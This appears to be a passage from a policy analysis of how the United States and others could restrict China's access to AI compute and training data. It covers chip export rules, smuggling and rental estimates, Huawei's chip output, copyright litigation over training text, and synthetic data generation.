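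In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the rules for buyers in China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies with a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies at 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 is well above the limit at 36,000.

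The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed to fill one. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, so this ceiling will rise slowly once American buyers move on to newer chips. An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

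Few chips seem to have reached China this way. Nvidia told investors that it had begun small shipments of the H200 to the region, worth under 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. By then, Beijing was pushing Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted chips for use outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting an H200 for Shanghai than for Malaysia. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. BIS returned every application without a decision, but both companies could apparently still rent chips that somebody else had bought.

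### The remote-access rule

Customers can rent computing time without any chip crossing a border. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that such rentals were a service outside its export rules. The government reversed that position in November 2026, when BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Unusually, the announcement credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

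Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the main test, in force since 19 November. A supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

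Separate buildings count together if they are "linked data centres", which their operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Without this rule, an operator could split a large cluster among several sites, each below the limit. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad finds the text unclear on whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together (*BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界*, 2026). A data centre renting 500 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies would comply on the first reading but exceed the limit more than sixfold on the second.

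The rule makes suppliers check their customers' customers. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), a chip seller must obtain the data centre's screening records, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls its clients. If the data centre can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The rule also applies to a client from an unlisted country if it is training or supplying a model for a Chinese company. These checks give the government information it otherwise lacks, but they depend on honest records of who is renting.

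The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If an operator starts using them to serve Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission. Operators that were already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* gives the deadline as 17 February 2027, and AnJie Broad stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS will judge each application separately and has published no criteria. These decisions could matter more than the threshold, since BIS could license most of the existing rentals or almost none.

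A separate licence requirement covers all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the size of the data centre. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk says that the four Asian countries have been hubs for chips bound for China or rented to Chinese developers. He finds Brazil's inclusion harder to explain, but mentions its growing computing capacity and weak disclosure of business ownership. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent need no licence as long as the supplier files monthly reports. These must include the end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exports to the United Arab Emirates also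 need licences, except for certain preapproved companies.

The rule also affects Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Factories and packaging plants can no longer clear many advanced designs themselves. They must treat these designs as controlled data-centre chips unless the designer has American approval. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

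The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips were never exported, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects officials to deal with this. The rule also exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. That could cover much of ByteDance's business, and an outsider would have trouble confirming that a cluster is used for nothing else.

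The third weakness is legal. BIS had supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. Congress did not pass the bill. BIS now says its 2023 rule always required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. Companies that relied on its earlier advice have good reason to contest that claim.

### What fits under 12,000,000 TPP

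TPP is trillions of operations per second times bit length. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers, and each step counts as two operations:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers, the chip is half as fast, but the result is the same. At 15,832 per chip, the limit of 12,000,000 allows 757 Nvidia H100s, or alternatively 333 B200s or 222 B300s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice as much in a year without a licence.

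With 16-bit numbers, 757 H100s can perform at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. For a real training run, 40% of that speed, or 3.0 × 10¹⁷, is a reasonable assumption. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, in which about 37 billion parameters are active for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the earlier formula, that took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the assumed speed, the 757 H100s would need 11 million seconds, a little over four months, to do the same training. The table applies the same calculation to larger models and to a fine-tuning run.

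| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 1% of GPT-5's compute | 6.6 × 10²³ | 25 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| GPT-5 (estimated) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| Grok 4 (estimated) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

DeepSeek's figures suggest that four months is slightly optimistic. The company reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. 757 chips would take about five months to supply that many chip-hours.

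Below the limit, a Chinese company can still fine-tune large models, run experiments and train the kind of model that surprised many Americans in early 2025. It can't pretrain a frontier model quickly enough to be useful, but efficiency gains will make the same hardware more useful. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then two years from now the company could match GPT-5 with a training run of about nine months.

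### Rented chips

ChinaTalk estimates that renting provided about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Rented chips tend to be newer than Chinese-made ones and to be in larger clusters, so they account for a third of the compute suitable for frontier training, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has found signs that four Chinese developers trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. The developers could only have rented or smuggled these chips. According to Fedasiuk, the White House has said that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Blackwell servers in Thailand.

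These estimates are uncertain. In April, two ChinaTalk teams using different methods each estimated China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of that to renting. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the total as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, partly because nobody outside the industry knows how much Chinese companies rent. In October, before the November rule, the Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million, with about 24% forecast to come from rented chips by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later.

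Rented capacity is concentrated, which should make enforcement easier. Three data-centre sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Sites that large are hard to hide, and their operators depend on American suppliers for replacement parts and newer chips. Some American companies were already withdrawing. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after officials raised concerns.

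In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop more than half of China's rented compute. Generous use of the recommender exemption, or rentals through intermediaries, could keep the share stopped well below that. The model measures only compute, and the delay in capability would probably be shorter because Chinese developers can also learn from American models.

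### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is harder to measure, since most of the evidence comes from smugglers who were caught. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the compute in China at the time and 3% of the world's.

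Epoch AI based this estimate on evidence from both ends of the trade. One half starts with indictments and press investigations into chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. The alleged diversions total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them in two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China, though they state explicitly only that $510 million worth arrived there. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not be in China, though American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation.

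Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling combines two methods. The first scales up from known cases using a guess at the share of smuggling that is discovered. The guess ranges from 10% to 80%, with a central value of 25% based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it contributes much of the uncertainty. The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and journalists can find them. The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

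Two other estimates point in the same direction. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ChinaTalk estimate starts from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed parts of its method.

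Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than 380 times the computing power that the November rule allows without a licence. If those chips were all in one place and as fast in practice as real H100s, they could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about a week. But smugglers sell many of them in small lots to different buyers, and a developer can't easily combine those lots into a frontier cluster. Smuggling has therefore weakened the controls most for work that needs only a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

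### Stockpiles

Export controls don't remove chips that a country already has. Before the April 2025 restriction, China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s in computing speed. It also kept the accelerators it had imported before earlier rules took effect. Buyers could add to this stock each time officials announced a restriction in advance or left a slightly slower chip uncontrolled.

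But a stockpile gets less useful as frontier training grows. If the largest runs need five times as much compute each year, a stock just big enough for one of them today will supply a fifth of what is needed next year and a twenty-fifth the year after. Older chips can still serve users and run experiments, which take up most of a developer's compute.

### Chinese production

American licences cannot control chips that a Chinese company designs and makes in China with equipment already there. Huawei is the largest maker of such chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950, has half the computing speed of an H100 and a seventh that of a B300. Multiplying the differences in volume and speed, Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce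 about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress of 1–2% of American production.

Sales figures give a very different impression because they count chips regardless of speed, and they also conflict with each other. The research firm IDC counted 2.0 million accelerators shipped to China in the first half of 2026, of which Nvidia supplied 34% and Huawei 28%, according to *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Another research firm, TrendForce, expected Chinese-designed chips to take nearly 90% of the market for the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026), which also reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to China in the first half. IDC may be counting products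 or sales channels that the others leave out. Both sets of figures show Nvidia losing market share, which by one count was 55% of units in 2025.

Huawei's first difficulty is that its manufacturer, SMIC, can't get ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC. Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese replacements for these machines until after 2030. Meanwhile, Huawei is making larger chips, stacking dies and connecting up to 8,192 chips in one system. These methods raise total computing power, but larger chips have more defects, and communication across thousands of chips is slower than within a single Nvidia rack.

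Memory may be the tighter limit for now. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all of its advanced capacity to them. That is far more than the 1.5 million finished accelerators, but dies can't become accelerators without HBM, which Epoch AI identifies as the main obstacle to higher output. According to Inc. Russia, Reuters reported that the shortage pushed the price of the Ascend 950DT above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. American controls on HBM and on the equipment for making it therefore probably limit Huawei more than the controls on finished chips do.

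Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and total compute. That gap would be acceptable if the aim is to preserve the American lead, but not if it is to limit China's absolute capability. If Huawei made as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia does in 2026, its output that year would be roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, more than four times China's whole stock today.

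### Whether the controls speed up substitutes

Critics, among them Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that the controls are helping to build a Chinese chip industry that will make them useless. Without Nvidia as a competitor, Chinese chipmakers get customers and revenue they could not have won on quality. Software developers, who used to write almost everything for Nvidia's CUDA system, also have a reason to support Chinese chips. The United States then loses the sales and the influence that came with them.

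Events of the past two years support part of this. Chinese officials responded to the 2025 restriction on the H20 by urging companies to buy domestic chips, and Nvidia has not recovered its position since Washington relented. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek has released software that makes Huawei's chips easier to use. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, concedes that Chinese accelerators are slower but points out that their supply is guaranteed, which no American company can promise after so many policy changes.

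The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's compute without replacing Chinese ones. Xu has said that Huawei can't supply even its home market. If machines and memory limit production, more demand for Huawei's chips mostly raises their price. The Chinese government also restricted H20 imports when Washington was willing to allow them, and Chan, a China specialist who testified to Congress, describes an aggressive drive for self-sufficiency in chips. The government seems unlikely to abandon that policy because American chips became easier to buy.

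The reply is convincing for the next few years. It is weaker for the 2030s, because the high prices Huawei can charge today also pay for research into memory and lithography, and the engineers who learn to train models on its chips will keep that skill. The objection also applies much more to controls on finished chips than to controls on equipment. The United States could sell China more accelerators while still denying it lithography machines and HBM. That would reduce the commercial advantage the controls give Huawei, but it would also give Chinese developers more compute immediately.

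## Data made by people: who holds it and what withholding it does

A few companies dominate each step in making an accelerator, but no such group controls the writing that models learn from. Developers download it from millions of websites, buy or copy books, sign contracts with publishers, collect what people post on social platforms and pay experts to write more. Some of these sources would be much easier to withhold than others.

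| Source | Who could refuse | Concentration of holders | Copies in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Site owners and the network companies that deliver their pages | Millions of owners, though many share a network company | Yes, in public archives going back to 2008 |
| Books | Authors, publishers, libraries | Hundreds of thousands of rights holders | Yes, in print, in scans and in pirate libraries |
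| News and pictures | Publishers and agencies | Many, with some large groups | Mostly, because other sites republish them |
| Posts and private messages | Platforms and, in some places, their users | A few companies | Some public posts, few private messages |
| Commissioned expert work | Vendors and the experts themselves | Unclear | Rarely, beyond the vendor and the buyer |

### How much text there is

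The usual estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). The paper starts from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, it estimates 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages and the basis of most open training datasets, holds about 130 trillion.

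Villalobos and his co-authors judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of that text for training without losing much performance. They then multiplied the usable part by three to five because a model can learn from the same text several times. Silicon Canals puts the result at about 300 trillion tokens. The estimate cited earlier, of 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, probably uses a stricter standard of quality and leaves out repetition.

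In 2024 the largest known training datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI forecast an 80% chance that developers would fully use the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Its median estimate was 2028, or about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text.

The forecast has held up fairly well so far. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and 2.4-fold growth would give 36 trillion a year later, which is what Qwen3 used in 2025. At that rate, training sets would reach about 86 trillion tokens in 2026 and 500 trillion in 2028. But compute growth suggests a later date. Villalobos's team expected the stock to last until a training run used about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as the largest run known in mid-2026. If compute grows fivefold a year, a run that size would come nearly three years after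 mid-2026, or later if developers keep moving compute into post-training. The 2028 date now looks slightly early, though good text on particular subjects may run short well before the web as a whole does.

Replenishing the stock of human-written text by hiring writers would be too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, comparable to the text in Common Crawl, and that their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

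### Turning crawlers away

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. A site owner can ask a crawler not to visit by naming it in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages, but the crawler can ignore the request.

The sites that supply the most training text restrict its use most often. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an audit of three training datasets that found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains supplying the most tokens, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. It also cites a finding that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

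These refusals cover a smaller share of the text itself. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a stronger system of consent and payment, restrictions on AI crawlers were almost unknown in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of tokens in the major web datasets and more than a quarter of tokens from the best-maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of the text in the C4 dataset and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

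Many site owners won't block every crawler, because they need readers to find their sites through search. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 9.5% of sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, but only 4.0% blocked the one Google uses for search.

Evidence on whether crawlers obey is mixed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found only moderate compliance, partly because some crawlers disguise themselves, and another that found that the major AI crawlers generally comply. *terms.txt* reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for site owners, caught the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared crawlers on sites that had refused its declared one.

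Cloudflare can also refuse to deliver a page, which a text file cannot do. In *Content Independence Day* (2025), the company announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes a public register of known bots that Cloudflare added later, and a payment system that withholds a page until an AI agent pays for it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, owners using the company's pay-per-crawl scheme set one flat price per request for a whole site.

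Network companies are the nearest thing to a control point on the open web. A government that wanted to keep a certain developer off millions of sites could not write to every owner, but it could instruct a few of these companies. It would still have to deal with crawlers that hide their identity, as Perplexity's did.

Blocking also comes too late for anything already in an archive. Common Crawl respects a site's refusal at the time of its visit but doesn't remove older copies when an owner changes the rules. A developer starting today can therefore train on a page collected in 2015 even if its owner has blocked every AI crawler since 2023, and would lose mainly what the owner published after the block.

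### Books

A developer needs only one copy of each book. Thubron reports in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that Anthropic collected more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. It also bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

Authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. He ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated files was not. Anthropic settled that August for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 per eligible work and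 that about 350 authors opted out, some hoping to win more on their own.

Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but that won't change any model already trained on them. Thubron notes that the ruling sets no binding national precedent, because no higher court will review it. If other judges follow Judge Alsup, authors will be able to demand money for pirated copies but won't be able to stop a developer from buying and scanning their books.

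Copyright could restrict training much more if developers had to pay for all their text at anything like the settlement's rate. Assuming 100,000 tokens per book, the settlement came to about three cents per token for about 50 billion tokens. At that rate, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would cost over $1 trillion. That is an extreme case, since the payment was for piracy and most web pages are worth far less than a book. But even at a hundredth of that rate, the text would cost about $11 billion, which few developers could afford.

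### News and licensed collections

Some news publishers already exclude particular developers. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and others admit OpenAI's crawlers but refuse its competitors'. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* attributes this pattern to licensing agreements. A government could control access through similar contracts, for instance by forbidding publishers to license their archives to certain foreign companies.

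A publisher that refuses AI crawlers would have trouble keeping its articles from AI developers. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a large web dataset, removed every site that refused AI crawlers, and then searched for passages of 50 consecutive tokens from the New York Times. Before the removal, 0.354% of documents contained such a passage, and afterwards 0.267% still did. Many of the remaining matches came from other sites that had republished the newspaper's articles.

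The legal-research company Ross Intelligence wanted to train a search tool on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, which includes short summaries of points from court opinions, called headnotes. Thomson Reuters declined to license the headnotes. Ross then got around the refusal by obtaining thousands of memos that a third party had built from them, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

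Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 and won an appeals court ruling in 2026. The court found that Ross had copied the headnotes for convenience, since the opinions were free to use. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes its conclusion: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross no longer operates. The ruling may deter others, but six years is too long to wait if the aim is to hold back a frontier developer.

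### What platforms hold

Social platforms and messaging services hold more text than the public web, and only a few companies own them. Villalobos and colleagues estimate about a quadrillion tokens on content platforms such as Facebook and Instagram and another quadrillion in messaging apps. Outsiders can't collect most of this text, so the owners can withhold it. But some owners also develop AI. Meta, for example, could hold back its competitors by withholding its data without slowing its own work.

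Adding all this material to the indexed web would postpone the data shortage by only about a year and a half, because datasets grow so quickly. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice because much of the writing is poor, several rival companies hold separate parts of it, and training on private messages would seriously breach users' privacy.

Privacy laws, mainly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, let users or regulators block the use of personal data even when a platform would allow it. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that regulators could use existing privacy law to stop companies from training on personal cloud files or transcripts of video calls, which could limit the data available for larger models. But the laws are meant to protect individuals, and much useful text contains nothing personal. They also don't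 clearly cover information that a model infers or generates about someone, which is one reason Hausenloy and colleagues want to extend them.

### What copyright law allows

US courts had not settled by early December 2026 whether developers may train on copyrighted text without permission. Trial judges have leaned towards developers. Besides Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta in 2025 on the evidence before him, but warned that a flood of competing AI-written works could change the result in a better-argued case. The appeals court in the Ross case treated lost licensing fees for training data as a real harm, which helps copyright owners, but it also stressed that Ross's tool only found existing passages and generated no text.

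The largest pending dispute is between OpenAI and a group of news publishers led by the New York Times. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works and that both sides are waiting for a ruling that could settle the fair-use question without a trial. The federal government took OpenAI's side in September. It warned that compulsory licensing could slow American developers, strengthen foreign ones and leave the market to companies rich enough to pay, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The US Copyright Office had been more cautious in May 2025, treating fair use as a case-by-case question.

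The US government does more than any other to restrict the supply of chips, but it argues against restrictions on data. Both positions serve the aim of keeping American developers ahead. Export controls restrict their competitors, whereas a general duty to license text would apply first to companies that American courts can reach.

European law gives refusal more force. A copyright exception permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, if the developer has lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. Mondaq's *Text And Data Mining For AI Training* explains that owners can reserve it through metadata or a website's terms and conditions. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he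 considers that the exception covers training language models in principle. His opinion doesn't bind the court, but Landauro and Foo (2026) note in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that the court usually follows such advice. They expect a ruling in the coming months.

The case also shows how hard it is to enforce a refusal. The publisher said Google had used its articles to train Gemini, but Szpunar saw no evidence of this and advised the court not to rule on the training questions. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) replies that publishers lack the information to prove such use. Laws that make developers disclose their datasets could give them some of that information.

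Publishers have a stronger position when a chatbot fetches their articles to answer a question. Szpunar thinks fetching an article may infringe their rights if the chatbot bypasses a paywall or recognisably reuses the article's wording. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes a similar view in the OpenAI case. A publisher that can block live access could keep recent reporting out of a chatbot's answers even if it can't remove old articles from the model.

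### What models lose when owners refuse

Fan and her co-authors tested the effect of websites refusing AI crawlers by training two 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They trained one on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on the same collection without the sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025. Removing those sites cut the collection's tokens by 8%.

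The model trained without the withheld sites averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. That gap comes from a single test, where they scored 57.5% and 52.2%. Without that test, the averages are 41.1% and 41.4%, so there is no clear difference between the models. The researchers then trained a third model that also left out 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens, and it averaged 42.6%.

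Withholding documents slightly reduced specialised knowledge, mainly in medicine. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and gave it 100 billion more, with or without the withheld documents from one field. Including medical sites raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a test of public-health and scientific claims. Including news, or mathematics and science, brought no consistent gain. In a shorter version of the experiment, even the medical documents made little difference.

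Fan and colleagues conclude that developers can respect websites' refusals without harming a model's general ability. That seems right for small models and the refusals of early 2025. But both models they compared were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment measured the effect of losing particular sites, not of having less text overall. Larger models also memorise more of their training text, so they may lose more when a rare document is missing.

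A developer could easily make up for a shortage on this scale anyway. Terms of service restrict 45% of the text in C4. By the formula for repeated data given earlier, even a developer that lost that share of its text could repeat some of the rest and get about 99% of the original value. This assumes that the lost text was no better than the rest, which is doubtful because the best-maintained sites refuse most often.

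A stricter test uses only text that its owners have expressly released or that is out of copyright. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including open-access research, government documents, old books, computer code and transcripts of freely licensed videos. They left out AI-generated text because the models that wrote it might have been trained on unlicensed work.

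They first trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from one of several datasets. The openly licensed text gave the best results on two tests of academic and scientific knowledge. Ordinary filtered web text did better on most of the other tests, and much better on everyday common sense. The open collection has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports, and models seem to learn how ordinary activities go from pages like these.

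They then trained two models of 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The first beat models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's original Llama, on more than half the tests and was far ahead on programming. The second was competitive with Llama 2, even though some sources appeared in its training up to 16 times. On most tests, both did worse than Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size.

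That last comparison can't show how much unlicensed text helps, because Qwen3 also had at least 18 times as much training. The main limit on open text is its quantity. At four bytes a token, Kandpal and colleagues' collection comes to about 2 trillion tokens before filtering. Three passes over that would roughly supply the GPT-4-sized run in the earlier example, but filtering leaves less text, and a current frontier run needs several times more. The larger Comma model took only about 8 × 10²² FLOP to train, or one six-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

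The two studies give different impressions of specialised knowledge because fields differ in who owns their literature. Much scientific writing is openly licensed because research funders require it, and much code is openly licensed too. In medicine, some large publishers do not allow crawlers, and the absence of their text is measurable. A government that wanted to withhold expertise would therefore have to start with fields where a few owners control most of the useful writing and little of it has leaked. General ability would be much harder to withhold, since a model can learn it from almost any large collection of text.

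### Paid experts and customer checks

Work that developers commission from experts looks easier to control. A vendor might pay doctors to write example answers, or programmers to devise tasks that can be checked automatically. No copies exist until someone orders the work, and the vendor needs enough information about its customer to bill them. Surge AI's billion dollars of revenue suggests that demand is also large.

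It is less clear that few companies control the supply. Hausenloy and colleagues name Scale AI, Surge AI and Appen as specialised vendors, but they don't estimate market shares. Even a concentrated market would be easier to enter than chipmaking, because a data vendor mostly recruits people who could work for someone else, while a competitor would need years to copy TSMC's factories. A Chinese developer that lost access to American vendors could hire Chinese doctors and programmers directly. It could also use a model to write the data for some tasks.

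Expert data is still easier to withhold than anything on the open web, and trying to withhold it would be reasonable. Hausenloy's team propose know-your-customer rules modelled on those banks follow to prevent money laundering. A vendor would confirm each customer's identity through independent sources, keep secure records of the customer's purchases and tell the government which developers had requested certain datasets. The checks would apply to transactions above a threshold that regulators set according to risk.

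That threshold would be hard to set. Five thousand expert-written tasks of 1,000 tokens each total 5 million tokens, about one seven-millionth of Qwen3's pretraining data, yet they could matter a good deal in post-training. A limit based on volume would miss such a sale. One based on price or subject would work better, though a buyer could still split an order among several vendors.

The proposal is also weaker against resale than the equivalent rules for chips. Buyers could use front companies, as chip smugglers have. An inspector can visit a chip buyer and count the chips, but a customer that passes on a dataset still has its own copy, so an inspection would not reveal the transfer. Vendors outside the countries with such rules would have no duty to check their customers.

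Hausenloy and his co-authors discuss the cost of setting up the checks, which they think common standards could reduce, but they don't discuss these ways around the checks. Their rule would identify buyers but not bar any sale. To keep expert data from a particular developer, a government would also need a list of prohibited customers or a licensing system like the one for accelerators. It would have to apply the same restriction to experts the developer hires directly.

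## Data made by AI models: synthetic text, checkable tasks and distillation

A developer that can't hire experts, or has used up the text it can collect, can have a model produce more data. The model can write or rewrite text, or attempt tasks that a program checks. The developer can also send questions to another company's model and train on the answers. Each method requires compute, a capable enough starting model and a way to tell good output from bad, but in very different amounts.

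### Writing and rewriting text

Most synthetic text begins as human text. A developer selects good documents from the web and asks a model to rewrite each one, for example as questions and answers or in the style of a textbook. The developer then throws out defective results and mixes the rest with the originals. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, each stretch of training text came either from real web documents or from a pool of those documents and encyclopedia-style rewrites of them.

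Rewriting text adds few facts, but it can make existing ones clearer and express them in several ways. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest known uses of the method. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models. About 6.5 trillion of these were rewritten web text, and most of the rest were computer code and text in other languages.

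Developers also use models to write kinds of text the web lacks, especially step-by-step reasoning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes the process in unusual detail. The team gathered 250 million mathematics problems and used two openly released models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, to write out solutions. It had no similar stock of programming problems, so it used GPT-OSS to generate 259 million.

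The main difficulty was repetition, because a model given the same request many times tends to write similar problems. The team therefore built each request from a randomly chosen algorithm, a snippet of real code and settings such as the difficulty and the field of application. To produce another 3.2 trillion tokens, the team retrieved web documents related to a question and asked GPT-OSS to use them to write a particular kind of text, such as a legal memorandum or a plan with its risks.

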